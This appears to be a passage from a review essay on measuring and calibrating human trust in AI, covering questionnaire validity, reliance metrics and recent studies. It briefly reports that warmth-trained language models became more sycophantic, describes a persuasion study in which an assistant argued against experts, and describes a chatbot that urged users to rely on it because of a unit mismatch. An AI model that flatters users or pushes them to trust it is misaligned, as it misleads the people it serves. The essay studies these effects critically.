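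The researchers conclude that the eight items measure one thing. They could hardly have found eight separate factors, because they used a single item per quality and one item can't form a factor. A one-factor model of eight items has 20 degrees of freedom, but the reported model has 17, so they had let three pairs of errors correlate. Even then, the RMSEA was .09. They ran a simulation to show that a correct model can produce such a value by chance, but in 95 per cent of the simulated samples the RMSEA lay between about .05 and .08. The real value is outside that range, so the simulation is evidence against the model, although they argue that it supports it.

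A single score also hides differences that users of the scale would want to see. The average rating was 7.9 for performing well across topics but 5.9 for handling personal data securely. Yankouskaya and colleagues recommend looking at individual items when such details matter. Their gender test covered all four levels of invariance and is relevant to comparisons between men and women who use language models. They excluded people who neither used a language model often nor relied on one, so the scale may work differently for the general public.

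Kopka and colleagues left ability, benevolence and integrity out of their questionnaire because they considered these to describe a trustee's trustworthiness, not the user's trust. They used the language model GPT-4.1 to write 60 candidate items about trust and distrust. Software removed unstable or repetitive items, leaving 28, and the researchers used ratings from ten experts to cut these to 10. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted well, and significantly better than a one-factor model, but the two factors correlated at −.84.

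The wording problem is clearest here. One trust item is "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice", and the first distrust item says that the respondent feels uncomfortable with the idea of following it. It is hard to see how these items could measure two different attitudes. The two-factor model may fit better only because people who agree with a statement don't always disagree equally strongly with its near-opposite.

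Kopka and colleagues also measured behaviour. Participants read a description of a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and self-care. Then they saw the AI's advice and chose again. Among the 146 whose first choice differed from the advice, trust scores correlated at .35 with switching to it, compared with .24 for scores on the Jian scale. Kopka and colleagues conclude that a scale made for a specific use predicts behaviour better. That is plausible, but the difference is small. If the two scales correlated at .67 in this group, as they did in the whole sample, a standard test of the difference gives a p value of about .09.

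The timing also favoured the new scale, because participants answered it after making their second choice and several of its items are about following or relying on the advice. A person who has just switched has a reason to say that they feel comfortable about following it. The Jian items are about the system in general, so answering them is a less direct way to justify the switch. Measuring trust after people have read the advice but before they choose again would rule out this self-justification.

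This scale is unusually promising for comparing trust in AI with trust in people. Nearly all its items describe the respondent's feelings and expectations about the advice, so they would make equal sense if the advice came from a doctor, and nobody would have to decide whether a machine can care. Such a comparison could establish whether trust in the advice is the same construct for both sources, but it would not test beliefs about ability, benevolence and integrity.

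### The same name for different things

With so many scales around, researchers need to know which ones measure the same construct, and the names of the subscales are a poor guide. Razin and Feigh compared the factors of 25 questionnaires for which researchers had reported reliability and validity, and sorted them into ten groups. Five are enough to show the confusion:

| Razin and Feigh's group | Nearest idea in Mayer and colleagues' model | Some names in the questionnaires |
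|---|---|---|
| Capability-based trust | Ability | Competence, performance, usefulness, cognitive trust, reliance |
| Affective trust | Benevolence | Benevolence, helpfulness, purpose, intention of developers |
| Structural trust | Integrity | Integrity, honesty, fairness, reliance |
| Shared mental model | None | Process, understandability, ease of use |
| Intent to use | Willingness to be vulnerable | Intention, confidence, reliance |

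"Reliance" occurs in three of the five groups. Depending on the questionnaire, it may mean that the system performs its task consistently, that it follows the norms people expect, or that the respondent intends to use it. None of these meanings includes actually acting on the system's output. Studies of "helpfulness" and "purpose" may concern the same construct, in which case a reader who searched for only one term would miss the studies that use the other.

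Where "process" belongs in the table affects the whole comparison between people and machines. Lee and See matched it to integrity. Razin and Feigh put it with understanding, the user's sense of how the system works and what information it has about their goals. If Razin and Feigh are right, a scale that separates performance, process and purpose shows that people distinguish knowing how a system works from thinking that it works well. That is much less surprising than separating a machine's integrity from its ability and benevolence, which the scale would not show.

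Razin and Feigh define affective trust as the belief that the trustee will support one's goals, and they warn against calling it "benevolence", which suggests that a machine is kind. Their broader definition avoids that suggestion, but it groups items about the system with items about its developers, who are a different trustee. Razin and Feigh formed the groups by reading the items and comparing the published factors. To show that two subscales in a group measure the same construct, researchers have to give both to the same people. Yamani and colleagues did this for the Jian and Chancey scales, and their result suggests that subscales can share a label without measuring the same construct.

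Razin and Feigh reject the name but think researchers still need the idea. In the studies they combined, general trust in a system had a partial correlation of .47 with capability-based trust, .40 with structural trust and .37 with affective trust. Beliefs about a machine's character correlated with trust almost as strongly as beliefs about its ability. The estimates for ability and affective trust varied widely between studies, so the order of the three is uncertain. Still, they are a reason not to assume that only performance matters, as the three-item version of the Jian scale might suggest.

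Razin and Feigh also compared their groups with a 2011 review of scales for trust between people by McEvily and Tortoriello. The most common dimensions in that review were capability, affective and structural trust. Capability-based and affective trust were also the most common among the 25 machine questionnaires, appearing in 19 and 15 of them, but only 9 had a factor for structural trust. Razin and Feigh still consider the two sets of dimensions closely alike, and infer that people deal with robots using mechanisms that evolved for trusting humans and animals. A simpler possible explanation is that researchers have been copying items and headings from human scales into machine scales for decades. Razin and Feigh themselves say that the influence of Mayer and colleagues is hard to overstate. Such copying would make the questionnaires similar even if the two kinds of trust were different.

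There is little evidence for the validity of either the machine or the interpersonal questionnaires. Of the 62 questionnaires for machines, 24 per cent had no analysis of reliability or validity, and another 24 per cent had only Cronbach's alpha. Razin and Feigh report that even fewer of the human scales in McEvily and Tortoriello's review had any empirical test of validity. So when an AI scale and an interpersonal scale give different results, it isn't safe to assume that the AI scale is the one at fault.

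## What a mismatched scale does to research on trust calibration

Many researchers use trust questionnaires to find out whether people trust an AI too much or too little. Answering this question of trust calibration requires comparable measurements of how much a person trusts the system and how much the system deserves that trust.

Calibration compares a person's trust with the AI's trustworthiness, and a rating of 5 out of 7 measures only the trust. That rating may be too low for an AI that is almost always right and too high for one that is wrong half the time. Even if we know the AI's accuracy, we can't compare it directly with the rating. We could convert the scale to percentages, with 1 as 0 per cent and 7 as 100, so that a 5 became 67 per cent. But a respondent who chose 5 to agree mildly that an AI is "very capable" was not estimating how often it is right.

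*How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless proposes cut-offs for the Human-Computer Trust Scale, a nine-item questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5. An average of 2.30 or less counts as undertrust, and 3.61 or more as overtrust. The cut-offs come from surveys about facial recognition, with 711 responses about its use by police and 227 about payments. Respondents watched a short video, filled in the questionnaire and chose a phrase to describe their trust, from complete distrust to complete trust. The researchers merged some of the phrases, then treated the lowest category as a sign of undertrust and the highest as a sign of overtrust.

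The cut-offs use no evidence about how well the systems worked, although "overtrust" is a claim about the system as well as the user. Someone who completely trusted a payment system that never failed would probably count as overtrusting it. The score can also miss overtrust, because it covers benevolence, risk and legal protection as well as competence. A respondent who gives 5 to both competence items, 3 to each of the three benevolence items and 2 to each of the other four, after reversing the two about risk, averages 3.0. That counts as adequate trust, even if the system fails half the time and the respondent badly overestimates it. Beltrão and colleagues say that the ranges are only a starting point for interpretation.

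### Beliefs, trust and reliance

Researchers also disagree about what should match what. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, found three meanings of "calibrated trust" in the literature, which correspond roughly to the calibration of beliefs, trust and reliance:

| Calibration of | What should match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Perceived and actual trustworthiness | Thinking that an AI is right 70% of the time when it is right 90% of the time |
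| Trust | Willingness to be vulnerable, and what the system's qualities justify | Refusing to let a reliable AI sort holiday photos unchecked |
| Reliance | Decisions to follow advice, and whether the advice is right | Dropping a correct diagnosis because the AI suggested a wrong one |

Schlicker and colleagues object that it is unclear how a degree of trust could match a property such as accuracy. One way to connect them is through the stakes. Suppose that acting on an AI's answer without checking it gains B if the answer is right and loses C if it is wrong, and that the AI is right with probability p. Acting without checking is worthwhile on average if

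$$pB > (1-p)C, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, p has to exceed .80. If it does nineteen times as much, p has to exceed .95. A user who correctly believes that the AI is right 90 per cent of the time should accept its answer in the first situation and check it in the second. The user's belief is equally accurate in both, so unwillingness to delegate is not by itself a sign of undertrust.

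How much trust a system deserves can also vary between people. In Schlicker and colleagues' examples, a novice might reasonably consider a diagnostic system with 85 per cent accuracy trustworthy because it beats their own judgement, while an expert might demand 95 per cent. The same system can also be more accurate for one person than for another with the same standard, as when a melanoma detector is right 95 per cent of the time on light skin and 80 per cent on dark skin. A single accuracy figure for the whole population would then be the wrong benchmark for both people.

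Reliance is easier to compare with a benchmark, because each piece of advice is usually either right or wrong. Many experiments use what *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the judge–adviser framework, in which a person receives advice and decides what to do with it. If participants answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, researchers can see what the advice changed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two measures by Schemmer and colleagues for this design:

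$$\text{following right advice} = \frac{\text{switches from a wrong answer to right advice}}{\text{all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice}}$$

$$\text{rejecting wrong advice} = \frac{\text{right answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

For example, two people, Ann and Ben, might each face 16 cases of the first kind, where the advice is right, and 4 of the second, where it is wrong. Ann switches to the right advice 12 times and to the wrong advice 3 times. Ben switches to the right advice 15 times and never to the wrong advice. Both switch in 15 of 20 cases, so counting only switches would show no difference between them. But Ann follows 75 per cent of the right advice and rejects 25 per cent of the wrong advice, while Ben follows 94 per cent of the right advice and rejects all of the wrong advice.

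*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. Ann's ratio is .75/.75 = 1, so she shows no ability to tell good advice from bad. According to the same paper, advice on a numerical estimate can help without being right if it moves someone closer to the right answer.

Counting how often people's final answers match the AI's tells us even less. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that agreement doesn't show whether the person was right at the start or how the advice influenced them. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants reported reliance below 3 out of 7 in 29 per cent of the trials in which they and the model agreed. In those trials, they had mostly followed their own intuition and happened to reach the same answer.

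People can also score poorly at rejecting wrong advice when their trust is well calibrated. Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and someone has no better source and cannot tell its right advice from its wrong advice. They do best by always accepting its advice, although this means they reject none of the wrong advice. To do better, they need a way to recognise the AI's mistakes, because lowering their trust would only make them reject good advice as well.

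Researchers often mix up these kinds of calibration. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), they measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow an AI's predictions. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Scharowski, 2024) cites a study that defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people follow the machine. Under that definition, a person can never rely on a machine without trusting it, so the data could not be used to identify people who use a system they distrust because they have no alternative.

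### Two advisers

Suppose that an AI adviser is right 90 per cent of the time and a human adviser 80 per cent. Clients rate both on seven-point subscales:

| | Accuracy | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | 90% | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Human adviser | 80% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A researcher who compares the average scores with the advisers' accuracy will conclude that clients undertrust the AI, because they give the better adviser the lower score. But clients correctly rate the AI higher on ability, so they may not be underestimating its accuracy. A campaign to persuade them that the AI is more accurate than they think may therefore be unnecessary.

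Making the AI more accurate could not remove this apparent undertrust. Even if the AI became infallible and every client rated its ability 7, its average would be (7 + 3 + 3)/3 ≈ 4.3, still below the human's 5.

The comparison fails because the rating covers three qualities and the benchmark covers only one. The low ratings for benevolence and integrity may still be justified, since an adviser can predict the market well and also steer clients towards products that earn its owner a commission. If the AI does this, it may deserve its 3s, and clients may be right to prefer the human despite the human's lower accuracy. To check, the researcher would need other benchmarks, such as how often each adviser recommended an expensive product when a cheaper one would have suited the client as well.

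Clients could also have given the 3s because they thought the questions made no sense for software, in which case the 3s are not judgements about the AI's character. Unless the ability items work the same way for both advisers, the ability ratings can't show that clients rank the advisers correctly. Even then, the ratings don't show whether a 6 is too high or too low for 90 per cent accuracy.

### Errors that follow from the mismatch

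If clients gave the AI its 3s only because of the wording, the gap between the average ratings doesn't reflect a difference in trust. This error follows from the measurement model, as the example of unequal intercepts showed. Georganta and Ulfert found lower ratings for an imagined AI colleague, which could be due to the same error, but they did not test the intercepts.

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) used a design that reduces the risk. In the study, 157 people played students choosing courses with a human adviser's help. In some conditions, the adviser missed an invalid choice and an AI assistant caught it. The researchers used a questionnaire on expertise, integrity and benevolence only for the human. For comparisons, they used three items with parallel wording for the adviser, the AI and the two as a team, such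 as "I can trust the information presented by the advisor."

The adviser's errors lowered trust in the adviser, but ratings of the AI did not change significantly, even though the AI had visibly corrected the errors. Awkward wording is a less likely explanation than it would be for a benevolence scale, because none of the three items is about whether software cares about anyone, but it is still possible because parallel wording doesn't guarantee equal intercepts or loadings. The measure is also too short to show whether participants saw the AI as more capable while their overall trust in it stayed the same.

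A second error is to count an increase in warmth as an improvement in trust. Suppose the AI adviser's developers make it friendlier. Its benevolence rating rises from 3 to 5, its ability rating stays at 6, and its average rating rises from 4 to about 4.7. A researcher who had already concluded that clients undertrust the AI would report better calibration, even though clients only see the AI as kinder and its accuracy has fallen from 90 to 85 per cent.

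The accuracy loss is realistic. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that training language models to be superficially warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. In the paper's own experiment, 407 British participants decided whether to approve an expert-recommended budget for a flood barrier, then chatted with an assistant that argued against the experts. Some got a warm version that used greetings, praise and emojis. They noticed the warmth, but it did not significantly raise their trust, so the experiment is not an example of the error. This error, too, follows from the arithmetic of averaging and depends on whether an intervention raises the benevolence ratings.

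The same experiment shows how a total score can hide opposite associations. Yazan and colleagues measured competent trust and emotional trust separately. Persuasion, meaning a loss of confidence in the experts, was associated with higher competent trust (a standardised coefficient of .196) and lower emotional trust (−.200). If we give the two scores equal weight and ignore the control variables, the total has a correlation of about zero with persuasion, so a researcher who had only the total would have reported that trust and persuasion were unrelated.

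There is a complication, because the two trust scores shared 60 per cent of their variance, a correlation of about .77. The simple correlation of competent trust with persuasion would then be roughly

$$.196 - .77 \times .200 \approx .04$$

and that of emotional trust about −.05. Neither kind of trust is related to persuasion by itself, and the opposite signs appear only when both are in the model. Persuasion seems to have followed the difference between them, a pattern that another sample should confirm before anyone builds on it. The researchers also measured trust after the decision, so these are associations and not evidence that trust caused anything.

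They also do not show a change in trust that a total score missed. So far, only the arithmetic shows that a total score could miss one. If an update raised the AI adviser's ability rating by one point while a scandal lowered its integrity rating by one, the average would stay at 4, and clients would appear not to have noticed either event.

### When people don't act on their ratings

Trust ratings can be only weakly linked to behaviour, which researchers sometimes treat as a sign that people are irrational. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites research in which self-reported trust did not reliably predict how people engaged with a system. In *Why not both?*, when participants switched to the model's answer, their trust scores were only 5.5 per cent higher than in other trials, whereas their reliance scores were 33 per cent higher.

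A mismatched scale can weaken the link without any irrationality. Suppose that people decide whether to follow an AI purely by their belief in its ability, and that ability ratings correlate at .40 with reliance. If benevolence and integrity ratings are unrelated to both, and all three vary equally, the correlation between the average rating and reliance is only

$$\frac{.40}{\sqrt{3}} \approx .23$$

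Subscales usually correlate with each other, so less is lost by combining them into one score. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, competent trust was the only kind that significantly predicted whether people ended up rejecting the budget, as we would expect if beliefs about ability matter most for such decisions. This result doesn't show that combining the scores had misled anyone.

The link may also vary with the trustee. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) compared a simple trust rating with scores on the Multidimensional Measure of Trust, the questionnaire whose moral adjectives many people had rejected for robots. The two correlated at .40 for a robot, but at −.11 for an AI and −.16 for a human. These correlations are imprecise, because the p values imply about thirty people in each group. Surprisingly, the two measures did not correlate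 positively for the human, even though moral adjectives should make the most sense for a human trustee.

Other researchers report a much stronger link. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), trust correlated at .80 to .95 with how often users switched to the AI's answer. But the researchers first sorted the interactions into groups by the user's last trust rating and then correlated the group averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose that trust correlates at only .30 with single decisions, so that it explains 9 per cent of their variance and leaves 91 per cent unexplained. With 50 decisions in each group, the correlation between group averages would be about

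$$\sqrt{\frac{.09}{.09 + .91/50}} \approx .91$$

Averages can therefore correlate at .9 even if the link is weak for individual decisions. The results are still informative about calibration, because users with high trust were less likely to reject correct advice but more likely to accept incorrect advice. Raising their trust would probably have reduced the first error and increased the second, without helping them tell good advice from bad.

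*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, describes students who trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, and calls this miscalibration. The students rated experts higher as sources of knowledge, but social barriers kept them from asking. A student who is embarrassed to ask a professor a basic question may sensibly ask a chatbot instead. Whether that is a mistake depends on how often the chatbot is right, how serious an error would be and whether the professor was an option. The studies show that ratings and behaviour can diverge, but they leave open whether a poorly matched scale is to blame in any of these cases.

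### Measuring calibration in 2026

Some recent studies measure the system as well as the person. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 British adults 15 predictions by an AI that checked photographs for skin cancer. They used five sets of pictures, each with a different mix of right and wrong predictions. Participants also got one of five introductions, ranging from no examples to a demonstration that blurring or rotating a picture could change the AI's prediction.

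Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Before and after the task, they completed a 30-item questionnaire about the system as a whole. Ventura and colleagues rescaled all the scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured calibration as their distance from six benchmarks. These included the AI's accuracy, its recall (the share of melanomas it caught) and its precision (the share of its melanoma warnings that were right).

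The accuracy slider can be compared directly with the benchmark because both are in per cent. Questionnaire scores have to be rescaled first. The average answer after the task was about 3.9 out of 5, which becomes about .73 after subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, or .78 after simply dividing by 5. Both are reasonable ways to rescale an agreement score, and a difference of five percentage points could easily turn undertrust into overtrust.

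The same people appear well calibrated or not depending on how researchers measure trust and which benchmark they choose. Average trust on the sliders was .70 and did not differ significantly from experienced accuracy in any of the five groups. The questionnaire score differed significantly from experienced accuracy in four groups but matched recall in four. The matches are uncertain because a nonsignificant difference doesn't prove that two values are equal, and Ventura and colleagues suspect that some matches arose by chance.

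The right benchmark for a system depends on what the person needs from it. Someone worried about missing a cancer should care more about recall than overall accuracy, because a detector that labels every mole harmless can be highly accurate if melanoma is rare.

The slider ratings also varied more with the introductions than the questionnaire scores did. People who had seen the demonstration of the AI's weaknesses trusted its predictions about six points *more* than those who had seen no examples, perhaps because they valued the openness. Whether this is a failure depends on where trust stood relative to the benchmark, though a researcher who assumed that warnings should lower trust might call it one.

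The three sliders correlated at .87 to .93, so participants hardly distinguished their trust in a prediction from its accuracy. Trust in a single prediction may mostly be a belief about whether it is right. Or participants may have moved three similar sliders together, particularly because they could earn a bonus for estimating accuracy well.

Ventura and colleagues' conclusion that participants noticed how well the AI performed doesn't follow from their analysis. They base it on the finding that the set of pictures explained about 6 per cent of the variance in slider trust but about 31 per cent of the variance in its distance from the benchmarks. Even if participants had noticed nothing and always answered .70, their distance from the accuracy they had experienced would have varied between sets, because the accuracy itself varied. The 6 per cent of variance explained in slider trust is better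 evidence that participants noticed something.

A system can produce the same kind of artefact while people are using it. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026, *CRiDiT*) built a chatbot that continuously compared an estimate of the user's trust, H, with an estimate of its own trustworthiness, M. They tested it with 15 participants on legal, financial and hiring tasks. The chatbot classified the state as over-trust if H − M exceeded a threshold of .06 to .08, depending on the task, and as under-trust if H − M was below the negative of that threshold.

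The chatbot's estimate started at .925, the score of its language model on a general multiple-choice test. The user's estimate started from a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 7, rescaled by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6. With a threshold of .06, participants would have needed an average of at least

$$1 + 6 \times (.925 - .06) = 6.19$$

to avoid the label of under-trust before they had typed a word. No one managed it, and every session began in that state. The interface responded to under-trust with a message that included "You can rely on it to improve efficiency." The system thus encouraged people to trust it more because their agreement ratings were lower than a test score. This comes closest to a demonstrated case of false miscalibration, though the cause was a mismatch of units rather than a scale written for people.

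Timing caused a further problem, because an observer lowered M as soon as the chatbot was about to give a flawed answer, but H could change only after the participant had seen and rated the answer. In one legal session, the gap was +.146 before the observer marked down a flawed answer, rose to +.384 afterward, and fell to +.158 once the participant had rated that answer. All three values were above the threshold of .06, but nearly all of the rise came from comparing the new M with the old H. Ding and colleagues conclude that the comparison should use the evidence behind the estimates instead of the difference between two summary numbers.

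### How people arrive at an accurate belief

Even a good measure of miscalibration doesn't reveal its cause. Schlicker and colleagues' Trustworthiness Assessment Model addresses this by describing how people use cues, such as a test result, a company logo or an answer they can check, to form a belief about something they can't observe directly. For the belief to be accurate, good cues must exist (relevance) and be accessible (availability), and people must notice them (detection) and give them the right weight (utilisation). Many people give heavy weight to a humanlike manner, for example, although any system can have one, whatever its abilities.

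The model helps explain why Ventura and colleagues found no improvement in calibration over the 15 cases. Participants never learned the correct diagnoses, so they lacked the most relevant cue, and practice could help little. Schlicker and colleagues warn against blaming people in such situations, because a belief can be inaccurate but justified by the evidence the person had.

They also compare perceived trustworthiness to a list of requirements with a box for each. People tick a box if they think the system meets the requirement, cross it out if they think it doesn't, and leave it empty if they aren't sure. A typical agreement scale has no equivalent of the empty box, so people who don't know may choose the midpoint, like people with moderate opinions. An accurate measure of beliefs would separate the two groups, because people who don't know need more information, while those with moderate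 opinions may already have enough.

### What imperfect scales are still good for

Many useful studies never compare an AI with a person. They ask whether an explanation, an apology or an error changes trust in one AI, and that requires less of a scale. If the item means in two conditions are μ₁ and μ₂, and the intercept and loading are the same in both, the difference is

$$\mu_2 - \mu_1 = (\nu + \lambda\alpha_2) - (\nu + \lambda\alpha_1) = \lambda(\alpha_2 - \alpha_1)$$

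The intercept cancels out when a study compares ratings of AIs between conditions. If the wording leads people to rate every AI's benevolence a point too low, they do so in both conditions, and the change between conditions is unaffected. Researchers who make only such comparisons, as in the studies that supported the Jian scale's total score, don't need proof that the items work the same way for managers and AIs.

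This defence has limits. An intervention can change what the items mean to respondents even if the AI stays the same. If researchers give a chatbot a face and a first name, respondents may feel less silly agreeing that it "cares", which would raise the item's intercept along with the score. Comparing how much an apology changes trust in an AI and in a person still requires equal loadings. A rise or fall in trust can also improve or worsen calibration, depending on how much people trusted the AI at the start and how much trust it warranted.

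### Choosing and reporting a measure

The choice of measure should therefore start from the claim the researcher wants to make:

| Claim | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| An apology raised trust in this AI | The same items in both conditions, and no sign that the apology changed their meaning |
| People find the AI less benevolent than a human | Identical items for both, with evidence of equal loadings and intercepts |
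| People overestimate the AI's accuracy | Estimates of its accuracy, and its actual accuracy on the same kind of task |
| People rely on the AI too much | Their answers before and after the advice, and whether each answer and each piece of advice was right |

Scharowski complains that few studies define trust and that the lack of validated questionnaires for AI makes results hard to compare. Researchers can easily fix some of this in the write-up. They can state whether they measured beliefs, trust or reliance, and print every item exactly as respondents saw it, including the name of the trustee. They can report ability, benevolence and integrity separately, with item means and any "not applicable" rates for each trustee or condition, so readers can see when a gap comes from one or two odd items. They can also state whether people rated their trust before or after acting on the advice.

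To judge whether a belief is too high or too low, researchers can ask for it in the same units as the benchmark. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures how people misjudge their own performance by subtracting the number of tasks they got right from the number they thought they got right. The same method works for advisers if clients say how many of 100 recommendations they expect each one to get right. If they said 75 for an AI that gets 90 right and 85 for a human who gets 80 right, they would be underestimating the AI by 15 and overestimating the human by 5. If the same clients still rated the AI higher for ability, at 6 against the human's 5, researchers would have a reason to check what "capable" means to them when the adviser is a machine.
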